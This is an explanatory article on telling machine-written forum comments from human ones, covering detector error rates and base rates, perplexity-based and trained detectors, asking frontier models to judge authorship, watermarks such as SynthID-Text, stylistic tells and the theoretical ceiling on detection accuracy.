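# Telling machine-written comments from human ones in online forums

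## What counts as a machine-written comment, and what a detector's error rates mean

A machine-written comment is one whose wording a large language model (LLM) produced, no matter who posted it. An LLM is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built on LLMs. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a browser has been able to get a fluent reply to a forum thread in seconds. Forum members, moderators and researchers try to tell such replies from human ones by reading them, by looking at how an account behaves, or by using a detector. A detector is any procedure that takes a text and returns a judgement or score of whether a machine wrote it.

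Some researchers expect detection to fail as models come to write more like people. Others hold that machine-written text can be detected, given enough of it, unless it is statistically identical to human writing. Geng and Poibeau (2025) reviewed the dispute in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* and suspect that it is less technical than it looks, because the two sides make different assumptions about how people use models and how much they edit the result. How well detection can work therefore depends largely on what a detector is supposed to find.

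### How a language model writes a comment

A model reads and writes tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a thread and an instruction to reply to it, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After the words "I've had this router for two", it might give "years" a probability of 0.6, "months" 0.2 and "weeks" 0.1, and divide the remaining 0.1 among thousands of other tokens. The program picks the next token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the following token, and the process repeats until the program picks a special token that ends the reply.

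Whoever runs the model can adjust how randomly it picks each token. A low "temperature" concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and at zero the model always picks the top one. Above zero, the same prompt can yield many different comments, and changing the prompt shifts all the probabilities. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) adds that the output also depends on the model's version, its system instructions, fine-tuning, translation and later revision. On that view, machine text has no single statistical profile, just as no one profile fits the writing of schoolchildren, lawyers and novelists.

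The style that most readers recognise as AI writing comes largely from post-training, a later stage of training. The first stage produces a base model, which continues any text in the same style, so it would continue a forum thread with more posts. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its replies, until it behaves as an assistant. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Anand, Singh and colleagues measured how this changes the prose. They gave base and post-trained versions of the same models identical openings from human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles, and kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero,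 a competitor, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

Base models have their own stylistic tics, though. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models, including base models, with human text on 24 features, and every model diverged on at least 15. All 13 began sentences with "However" more often than humans did, by 332% on average. Some detectors can also identify base-model text. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector called DivEye reached 97.33% accuracy on the base version of the open model OLMo-3-7B and made no errors on some of the post-trained versions. The tiny base-model figures for Pangram and GPTZero probably reflect their training data, which is mostly assistants' output. Still, base-model text was harder to detect in both experiments, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base model, Llama 3.1,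 came closest to human style overall. People who paste a model's answer into a forum almost always use an assistant, so the comment usually has the assistant's style.

### Who posts the comment and who words it

A bot account is a forum account run entirely by software. A language model may write its posts, but many bots only send reminders or enforce a forum's rules. Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-moderated forums, began putting an "App" label on the profiles of automated accounts on March 31, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the company removes about 100,000 accounts a day and may ask a suspicious account to confirm that a person is behind it, without asking who that person is. Digg, a Reddit competitor, shut down in March 2026 after failing to contain its bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are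 Human*.

Checking that a user is human does not stop a person from copying a thread into an AI assistant and posting the answer under their own name. Reddit allows people to use AI to write posts and comments, though each community's moderators may set stricter rules, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*.

AI-assisted text includes a person's draft that a model has polished or translated, and a model's draft that a person has reworked. Forums have conflicting policies on it. The guidelines of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, say "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments." The EA Forum (2026), the discussion board of the effective altruism movement, includes correcting the grammar of a non-native speaker's draft among its recommended uses of AI.

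In October 2026, the Reddit forum r/opensource barred AI projects and told non-English speakers to "find a different community". Its moderators said they did this because they could not tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones (Zorz, 2026, *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*). Another of the forum's moderators publicly objected to the rule.

### Why "written by AI" has no single boundary

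Researchers, like moderators, differ on what counts as machine-written. Geng and Poibeau compare three published definitions. The broadest, from a 2023 survey by Crothers and colleagues, covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which includes every human draft that a model has touched up. In a 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues define machine-generated text as "cohesive, grammatically sound, and pertinent content generated by LLMs". This definition leaves unclear whether a human draft polished by a model counts and, read literally, excludes rambling text from a model.

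Schnell formalizes the problem by letting $Z$ be the full history of how someone produced a text and $X$ the finished text. Whoever builds a test collection applies a rule $g$ that turns each history into a label, $Y = g(Z)$, which is either "human" or "AI". The detector has to infer $Y$ from $X$ alone. Changing the rule changes the detector's error rates, even when the texts stay the same. A detector can therefore score very well under a rule that has little to do with what its user wants to know.

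*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) sets out a finer scale with six levels, from fully human text (G0) through autocomplete-style help (G1) to the output of a multi-step pipeline (G5). *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) instead uses an edit ratio, which is the number of words that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the human draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. If the model replaces ten words in a 50-word comment, the ratio is 0.2. The ratio measures only changes in wording, so a faithful machine translation would score close to 1 even if every idea in it came from the person.

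In a corpus that included Reddit answers and stories, Shan and her co-authors found that editing and full generation affect texts differently. Fully generated texts had higher lexical diversity than human ones (two standard deviations higher on average) and higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a text spreads its use of words (one standard deviation higher). In edited texts, diversity rose only slightly and entropy fell. These results don't fit a single scale on which edited text is a fainter version of generated text, so a detector trained to recognize fully generated text may miss editing altogether.

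An experiment by Geng and Poibeau shows that a detector's score can be a poor guide to whether a model has polished a passage. They had five models polish or rewrite the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, using four slightly different prompts, and ran the results through the detector Fast-DetectGPT. In one configuration, Turing's original scored 33% machine-generated. The twenty rewrites scored between 19% and 79%, half of them lower than the original.

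The definition of a machine-written text also changes the error rates of commercial detectors. GPTZero labels texts "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and attaches a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms under the "AI" label. Counting "Mixed" essays as AI use, and accepting lower confidence, raised the false-alarm rate about tenfold. The reported share of machine-written comments depends on the definition too. Suppose that, of 1,000 comments on a forum, 20 are answers pasted from a model and another 80 are human drafts that a model polished. The machine-written share is 2% if only the pasted answers count, and 10% if the polished drafts are included.

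### What the error rates measure

Most detectors return a score, and someone has to pick a threshold above which a text counts as flagged. Two rates then describe the detector's performance. The true-positive rate is the share of machine texts that it correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. With TP and FN for machine texts caught and missed, and FP and TN for human texts wrongly flagged and rightly passed:

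$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so neither means much alone.

AUROC, a common summary that needs no threshold, is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) measured 0.292 for a widely available detector on Kazakh, which means that the detector usually ranked the human text as more machine-like. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones so lax that no moderator would use them, many studies also report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, often 1%. *AEyeDE* (2026) does so, arguing that a false accusation is unacceptable in academic or forensic use.

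A moderator needs to know how likely a flagged comment is to be machine-written. That depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among all the texts the detector checks.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments are machine-written, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 12 of the 20 machine-written comments and 49 of the 980 human ones, so only about one in five of its 61 flags is correct. The 939 unflagged comments include the 8 machine-written ones it missed.

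Now suppose the false-positive rate is 0.01% and everything else stays the same. Among 100,000 comments, the detector would flag 1,200 of the 2,000 machine-written ones and about 10 of the 98,000 human ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be correct.

In general, for base rate $b$, true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

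The table applies this formula to a detector that catches 60% of machine texts.

| False-positive rate | 2% of comments machine-written | 10% machine-written | 50% machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% of flags right | 57% | 92% |
| 1% | 55% | 87% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

When machine comments are rare, catching more of them does little to make a detector's flags more reliable. In the first example, raising the true-positive rate from 60% to 95% lifts the share of correct flags only from 20% to 28%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 1% lifts it to 55%. Schnell gives the example of a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine essays. Its flags are correct 16% of the time if 1% of the essays are machine-written, and 95% of the time if half are. So a reading of "98% AI-generated" does not necessarily mean a 98% chance that a machine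 wrote the text. The number may be a rescaled score or the share of sentences that look machine-like, and even a true probability would depend on an assumed base rate.

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on the texts used to measure it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used detectors whose thresholds gave a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark human text, but found higher rates on ordinary web pages. The errors clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates rather than the prose triggered some of them.

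### Why forums are a hard setting

Comments are short, which is probably the most serious obstacle to detecting machine-written ones. Many detectors average a value computed for each token, and an average over few tokens is noisy. Janga and Zhan (2026) work out how this affects error rates in *How Short Is Too Short?* If the typical human score stays the same at every length, the standard deviation of human scores is proportional to one over the square root of the number of tokens. A threshold that allows 1% false positives is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. On texts a quarter as long, the standard deviation doubles, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2% of human texts cross it.

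Real detectors can behave this way. Janga and Zhan set a threshold for the detector Binoculars using 200-token passages, aiming for 5% false positives. At that threshold, it flagged 29.4% of 10-token human passages. Resetting the threshold for each length brought false positives back to about 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 10.5% of machine passages at 10 tokens, compared with 59.1% at 200. Researchers often avoid the problem by discarding short texts, which leaves them with less data. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) restricted one experiment to Reddit posts of more than 300 words, partly to suit detectors' recommended minimum lengths, and kept about 33,000 of some 60,000 posts.

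Comments are also informal, while much of the human text developers use to tune detectors is edited prose. Error rates can vary widely even between two kinds of formal text. In Janga and Zhan's tests, a simple likelihood-based detector with one threshold for all 50-token passages wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. Comments with slang, typos and half-sentences differ more from Wikipedia and news than those two differ from each other, so an error rate measured on edited prose is a poor guide to a detector's performance on a comment thread.

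Schnell recommends that a teacher who doubts an essay ask for drafts or have the student defend the argument aloud, because new evidence is more useful than a more confident judgment of the same text. A forum moderator can seldom do either, because most commenters write under pseudonyms, and a commenter who used an AI assistant could use it again to answer the moderator's questions.

On a forum with 10,000 comments a day, 2% of them machine-written, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 490 human comments every day, usually for volunteers to sort through. A rate of 0.01% would reduce that to about one a day, but the threshold needed to achieve it on short comments may let nearly all the machine-written ones through.

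## How automatic detectors work

Automatic detectors work in four main ways. Zero-shot detectors measure how predictable the wording is to an existing language model. Trained classifiers learn to tell human and machine texts apart from large collections of both. Watermark tests look for a pattern that the company running the model added to the wording as the text was generated. Since 2026, pasting a text into a leading general-purpose model and asking whether a person or a machine wrote it has also been practical.

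### Scoring how predictable the words are

A model that can write text can also score existing text. The detector runs the model over a finished comment and records the probability the model gave each token, based on the tokens before it. Less likely tokens are more surprising. A token with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of surprise, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and a probability of 1/4 gives 2 bits.

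Take two replies of four tokens each. The model gives the tokens of the first reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, so they carry 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, an average of 1.75. The tokens of the second have probabilities of 0.25, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.03125, which works out to 2, 4, 1 and 5 bits, an average of 3. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log_2 q_t(x_t)}$$

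Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $q_t(x_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the token at position $t$. The first reply has a perplexity of about 3.4 and the second a perplexity of 8, so predicting each token was roughly as hard as choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens in the first reply and 8 in the second. Text written by language models tends to have low perplexity when scored by a language model, so the simplest zero-shot detector flags anything below some perplexity threshold and would flag the first reply.

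A low perplexity only means that the words were easy to predict, and people often write predictable text. A forum reply such as "Thanks in advance, any help would be greatly appreciated" consists of set phrases. Famous passages are even more predictable to the model because they appear many times in its training data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the Declaration of Independence as an example of a human document on which perplexity-based detectors fail.

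Perplexity can also make machine-written text look human. If someone asks an assistant how to mend an accordion with dental floss and posts the answer, a detector will rate many of its words as improbable because it doesn't have the question. It needs to measure how surprising the words are for a text on that subject, and the two best-known zero-shot detectors each try to correct for the subject's effect on perplexity.

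**Fast-DetectGPT** compares each token with the alternatives the model had at the same position. Its predecessor, DetectGPT, made many slightly reworded copies of a text and checked whether the original was more probable than the copies. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) replaced the rewording with random draws from the model's own next-token probabilities, which made detection about 340 times faster. *Glimpse* (2024) illustrates such a set of probabilities with the word "President", after which a model might give "Joe" 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. The score, in the form that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, write it, is

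$$S = \frac{\sum_t \log q_t(x_t) - \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\log q_t(\tilde{x}_t)\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_t \operatorname{Var}\left[\log q_t(\tilde{x}_t)\right]}}$$

where $x_t$ is the actual token and $\tilde{x}_t$ is a random draw at the same position. The numerator is the amount by which the text is more probable than a typical draw, and the denominator puts that amount on a common scale. A high score points to a machine.

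To continue the example, suppose a random draw averages 2.5 bits at each of the four positions, with a variance of 2.25. A typical draw then totals 10 bits, with a standard deviation of 3. The first reply totals 7 bits and scores $(10-7)/3 = 1$. The second totals 12 and scores about −0.67. But if the second reply is about accordions and dental floss, a random draw might average 3.5 bits per position, or 14 in total. With the same standard deviation, the reply now scores about +0.67 and looks more machine-written, although its perplexity is still 8.

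Zhou and colleagues prove that human text cannot score higher on average than machine text on Fast-DetectGPT if the detector uses the model that wrote the text and the temperature is close to zero. At that temperature the model always picks its most likely word, so human text can match its score but not exceed it. Assistants normally run at higher temperatures, and a detector rarely has access to the right model, so the case for using Fast-DetectGPT in practice rests on experiments.

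**Binoculars** makes a similar correction with a ratio. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) uses two related models, an "observer" and a "performer". The numerator is the performer's average surprise at the actual text. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, is the performer's average surprise at the tokens the observer would have predicted:

$$B = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \log q_t(x_t)}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log q_t(v)}$$

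Here $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the observer and the performer assign to each token $v$ in the vocabulary. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. If the denominator is 2.5 bits, the first reply has a ratio of 0.7 and the second a ratio of 1.2. If the odd subject raises the denominator to 3.5 bits, the second reply's ratio falls to 0.86.

Small choices in the code can matter when a text is short. The version of Binoculars in *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of detectors on social media posts about disasters, includes a few positions in the denominator's average that it leaves out of the numerator's, some of them special tokens. One or two extra positions make little difference to an essay but are a noticeable fraction of a 15-token post.

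Neither correction fully prevents formulaic human writing from being flagged as machine-written. When someone quotes a well-known passage, the model gives each actual next token a probability close to 1. Each token is then slightly more probable than a typical draw from the model, and over a few hundred tokens these small differences add up to a high Fast-DetectGPT score.

Zero-shot detectors need no labeled examples, but they need access to a model's word probabilities. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the full probabilities of their best models. *Glimpse* estimates the missing probabilities, but most researchers use small open models as stand-ins. *SPADE* (2026) ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on three pairs of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. Stand-ins work to the extent that different models assign high probabilities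 to the same words.

Small models also need little computing power, which helps in studies of whole forums. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli chose Fast-DetectGPT for *Machines in the Crowd* (2025), their study of 38 million Reddit comments, partly because a trained classifier or a commercial service would have been too slow. They also expected classifiers trained on news and essays to do badly on conversation, and they had no large labeled set of Reddit comments to train a better one. To keep the scores reliable, they scored only the 9 million comments with at least 250 tokens, so the results don't cover the other three-quarters.

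### Learning from matched examples

A trained classifier is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a score. During training, a program shows the network texts labeled human or machine and adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so it uses whatever separates the two groups. If the human texts are restaurant reviews and the machine texts are essays, the network learns to tell reviews from essays.

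Pangram, the commercial detector introduced earlier, is the best-documented attempt to prevent this. Its developers, Emi and Spero, paired almost every human text in the training set with a machine-written one, which they call a "synthetic mirror". For a review, they asked a language model to write another review of the same business with the same star rating and length. For an essay, they had a model propose a title and then write an essay of the same length under that title. Sometimes they also supplied the opening sentences of the human text and had the model continue from them. They removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", which would have let the network identify machine text without learning anything about the prose.

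Their second step was to train on the detector's own mistakes. They had a pool of about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier, but adding more random examples stopped helping at about 40,000 per type of text, and accuracy stuck below 98%. Most pairs were too easy to teach the network anything. So Emi and Spero did the following:

1. Train a first version on 40,000 examples of each type.
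2. Run it over the large pool of human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags.
3. Write a mirror for each of these texts and add both to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat for as long as the new version beats the old one.

The method is aimed at formulaic human writing. A bland, predictable human review goes back into training alongside a machine-written version of it. Since both are bland, the network has to learn some other difference between them. The developers report that this cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on human texts held out from training.

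A classifier depends on what its training data cover. Zhou and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a detector trained mostly on one kind of text did well on that kind and poorly on others, so they balanced their training set across eight domains. Pangram's 2024 pool included 15 million reviews and a million question-and-answer texts, but no category for ordinary discussion threads. Its developers also discarded machine texts under 50 words from their benchmark because such short outputs were usually refusals. As a result, the benchmark contained no machine texts as short as many forum comments.

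Detectors can also miss text from new language models. In 2024, Emi and Spero found that Pangram caught more than 99% of the output of seven open models that were not represented in its training data, and they predicted that it would keep working as models became more capable. But some of the seven, such as Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so their style was not really new to the detector. In May 2026, Pangram acknowledged that text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had in some cases been passing as human, and said that its version 3.3 update focused on those misses. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram's miss rate on machine-rewritten abstracts depended strongly on which model version had rewritten them. A trained classifier therefore needs regular retraining, and its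 error rates may be worse than the published ones for some weeks after a new model comes out.

#### Mixed texts

Pangram distinguishes two ways a text can be part human and part machine. In the first, a person writes two paragraphs and has ChatGPT add a third, so each sentence has one author and the detector has to find the boundary. In the second, the person asks ChatGPT to rework the whole draft, and it is no longer possible to tell which of them wrote which words.

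Pangram designed version 3.0 of its detector to score how much AI has edited a human text. The company had three language models edit human texts according to 303 different instructions, then measured how much each result differed from the original on a scale from 0 to 1. It then trained a network to predict that score from the edited text alone, since a teacher or moderator won't have the original. In one example, a paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro scored 0.52 ("lightly edited") after a request to clean it up, 0.79 ("moderately edited") after a request for more vibrant language, and 0.89 ("fully AI") after a request to rewrite it in Ishiguro's style.

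Like the edit ratio described earlier, this score does not measure where the ideas came from. When the company applied version 3.0 to peer reviews from a machine-learning conference, one reviewer wrote that he had drafted his reviews in Chinese and had GPT translate them. His five results ranged from light to heavy editing. Another reviewer had used a model only to smooth her English, and version 3.0 marked all of her reviews as human. People who use AI to take part in an English-language forum could get similarly uneven results.

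Later versions of Pangram give more detail about where the machine text is. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), which applied version 3.3 to whole books, Pangram splits a text into windows and returns a label, an editing score and a confidence level for each. The study scored each book by the share of its windows not labeled human. Most forum comments probably fit into a single window, so a moderator gets one judgment, with no other windows to compare it to. Version 4, described in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), is better at finding the boundaries between human and machine text and at handling passages where the two alternate.

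Pangram has also published two small versions of its detector, with 3 billion and 355 million parameters, that anyone can download and run on a laptop. It released the 60,000 texts used to train them as well. Outside researchers can inspect and retrain these models, unlike the paid service. The license forbids commercial use, and Pangram says that no one should use the models to enforce an AI policy at a school or workplace. The machine-written training texts come from three 2025 models, so the small versions are likely to fall further behind as new models appear unless someone retrains them.

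### Asking a general model who wrote it

The simplest way to use a language model as a detector is to ask it whether a comment is machine-written. *CrisisFake* asked a model to decide whether a post was primarily human-written or AI-generated, considering only the text. To get a score instead of just a verdict, it compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers. If the model gives "AI" a probability of 0.03 and "HUMAN" 0.01, the score is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75.

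Other prompts list cues for the model to look for. One in *READER* (2026) gives a human example, a machine example and a list of cues for each. The machine cues include a steady tone, formulaic openings and closings, and thorough coverage without specifics. The human cues include sensory detail, asides, self-corrections and structure that is messy in places. The model must return a verdict and a rationale of two to five sentences.

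Until recently, few researchers took seriously the idea of asking a language model whether AI wrote a text. Earlier studies had found that prompted models tended to give the same answer whatever the text and did worse than trained detectors. In May 2026, when someone accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, the magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story and was widely mocked for it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue that models became good enough for this only a few months later. They gave the same prompt to 72 models from the previous two years. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, not much better than chance, while the best models of November 2026 were right about 94% of the time.

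Desai and colleagues give the model no examples or list of cues in their prompt. They ask it to judge separately who came up with the ideas and who wrote the prose. The model must first list every major relevant feature of the text. For each one, it states whether the feature points to a human or an AI and how strongly, quotes a passage as evidence, and explains the connection. It then weighs the evidence, names the deciding factor, and estimates the AI share of the ideas and of the prose, each from 0 to 1. The researchers count a share of 0.5 or more as AI. The models had no web access or other tools.

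The observations explained the verdicts, and asking for them also improved the verdicts. GPT-6.1 Sol gained more than 10 percentage points at recognizing human ideas in machine-written prose. Desai and her co-authors suggest that the ability comes from newer models having trained on a web that contains a lot of machine-written text. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data to check.

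A moderator would find reasons and quotations much more useful than a number, because a commenter can dispute them. But they may not be what caused the verdict. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged fully human texts, 9.5% of its explanations cited a date in the text as proof that it was written before language models existed. Yet the dates had almost no influence on its verdicts. When researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four verdicts on prose or on ideas changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

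This method needs only access to a strong model and a small budget. Desai and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents averaging 751 words. Pangram 4.1 charges $0.05 per 100 words, or $376 for the same documents. For a forum with 10,000 comments a day of 100 words each, Pangram would cost about $500 a day and Sol at most about $270, assuming that a short comment costs no more than a long document.

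### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator adds to the model's word choices as it writes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known version in 2023. Before each token, the program uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, and makes the green ones somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens and check whether there are more than chance would produce.

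Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described in *Nature* in October 2024 and used in Gemini, watermarks text by holding a tournament between candidate tokens. A secret key, combined with the last few tokens, assigns each token in the vocabulary a random score, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1. The program draws two candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. The real system runs many rounds with fresh scores, which strengthens the watermark. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is as likely as it would be without the watermark. In a live trial on almost 20 million Gemini responses, Google found no meaningful difference in how users rated watermarked and ordinary answers.

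In the earlier router comment, the next word was "years" with probability 0.6, "months" with 0.2 and "weeks" with 0.1. Two random draws are the same word about 41% of the time, and the tournament then has no effect, so the winner's score is 1 half the time. In the other 59% of cases, two different words compete, and the winner's score is 1 three-quarters of the time. The chosen token therefore has a score of 1 about 65% of the time, compared with 50% in ordinary text. When one word has a probability of 99%, the figure is barely above 50%, so factual answers and set phrases carry a weak watermark.

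To test a text, someone with the key recomputes the scores and counts. If $k$ of $n$ tokens have a score of 1, the number of standard deviations above chance is

$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

At a rate of 65%, a 200-token text would have about 130 such tokens instead of 100, which gives $z = 4.2$. Fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance. A 20-token comment would have 13 instead of 10, which gives a $z$ of only 1.3. About 13% of unmarked comments would have at least that many. More tournament rounds reduce the length needed for detection, but a reply of a dozen words has very few tokens in which to detect a pattern.

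An advantage of this simple test over the other methods is that its false-positive rate can be calculated and doesn't depend on how the human author writes, so formulaic or non-native writers are no more likely to be falsely flagged. But only the model's operator can plant the pattern, and testing for it requires the secret key or the random-number generator, which Zhou and colleagues note the public often does not have. One company's test also can't identify text from another company's model. Open-weight models are even harder to cover, since whoever downloads one controls the program that picks the tokens and can leave the watermark out. In 2024, Emi and Spero considered watermark-based detection impractical for this reason, and because studies had found that paraphrasing the text with a second model removed the pattern.

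Legislators have begun to require that AI output be marked, but the rules only partly cover forum comments. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of text-generating systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible, and exempts tools that only help with standard editing. As adopted in 2024, the Act set a start date of August 2, 2026, though the European Commission later proposed extra time for systems already on the market. China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata labels since September 2025, but the metadata is lost when someone copies the text into a comment box. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text.

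### Dashes, stock words and "not X but Y"

Most forum members use no software and rely on surface signs. The best known are the long dash, stock words such as "delve", phrases such as "it is important to note", and the construction that denies one thing to assert another ("This isn't a router problem, it's a trust problem"). These signs have a real basis, since the models in Desai and colleagues' study repeatedly identified balanced contrasts and aphoristic lines in GPT's writing, and stock idioms in Gemini's opinion pieces. They also identified punctuation habits. GPT used curly quotation marks and left out the comma before "and" in a list, Gemini mixed curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude put spaces around its dashes.

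When few comments are machine-written, even a telling sign is poor evidence about any one comment, and the same is true of a detector's flag. Suppose that 10% of machine-written comments and 2% of human ones contain some phrase. If 2% of a forum's comments are machine-written, a reader who accuses everyone who uses the phrase will be wrong about ten times in eleven. Several signs together are better evidence than one, but they tend to occur together in human writing too. Someone who learned to write from business reports may use dashes, contrasts and stock words together, and curly quotation marks often come from a phone's keyboard.

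The same phrase can be very informative about a whole forum. Suppose it appeared in 2% of comments before ChatGPT existed and now appears in 2.8% of 100,000 comments. Random variation in a sample of that size is only about 0.04 percentage points, too small to plausibly explain the rise. Under the rates above, a rise of 0.8 points means that about a tenth of the comments are machine-written, though nobody can say which ones. This estimate assumes that people's own habits haven't changed. It will be too high if people have picked up the phrase from reading AI text, and too low if newer models use it less or users tell their assistants to avoid it.

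*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on the amount of text without counting particular words. The researchers compressed texts with gzip, a standard program that saves space by replacing repeated strings. In documents of about 480 words, machine text shrank more than human text on average, which means it was more repetitive. The difference grew with length, because after about 20 sentences the machine texts kept becoming more compressible while the human ones leveled off. The separation was weaker between posts from Moltbook, a network where AI agents talk to one another, and Reddit posts from before 2018. Short posts contain few repeated strings for gzip to find, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

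## What theory says about the limits of detection

Every detector that works from the text alone relies on some difference between how people and models write. The size of that difference limits how well any such detector, present or future, can perform. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved such a limit and argued that it will fall toward the accuracy of random guessing as models get better at imitating people. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied a few weeks later that a large enough sample will reveal any difference that remains. The two results are compatible. The groups disagree mainly about what to expect in practice, which depends on facts about future models that neither theorem establishes.

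### A ceiling on every detector

Imagine a list of every possible comment, with the probability that a person would write it and the probability that a model would. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the largest gap, over all possible groups of comments, between the model's chance of writing a comment in the group and a person's chance:

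$$\text{TV}(m,h) = \max_A \left[\, m(A) - h(A) \,\right]$$

Here $m$ and $h$ are the machine and human probabilities, and $A$ is any group of comments. Suppose 30% of machine comments and 20% of human ones open by thanking the previous poster. The gap for that group is 0.1, which is the TV if no other group has a larger gap. The TV ranges from 0, when the two kinds of writing are statistically identical, to 1, when they never overlap.

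A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a group of comments, namely the ones it flags. Its true-positive rate is the model's chance of landing in that group, and its false-positive rate is a person's chance. The difference between the two rates therefore can't exceed the TV:

$$\text{TPR} \le \min(\text{FPR} + \text{TV},\ 1)$$

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The highest curve the inequality allows starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 where the false-positive rate is 1 − TV. The area under it gives the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved:

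$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^{1-\text{TV}} (x + \text{TV})\,dx + \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine comments a detector can catch at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.719 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

If the total variation distance between human and machine comments is 0.1, a moderator who keeps the false-positive rate at 1% will miss at least 89% of machine comments. If 2% of the forum's comments are machine-written, at most 18% of the flags will be correct.

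The proof makes no assumptions about how the detector works, so the limit applies equally to a trained classifier, a leading general-purpose model and a human reader. It also covers paraphrased text if $m$ describes the paraphrases. But the relevant TV distance depends on what the detector can see. Someone with a watermark key has more information than someone with only the words, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe watermarking as a way to increase the TV distance.

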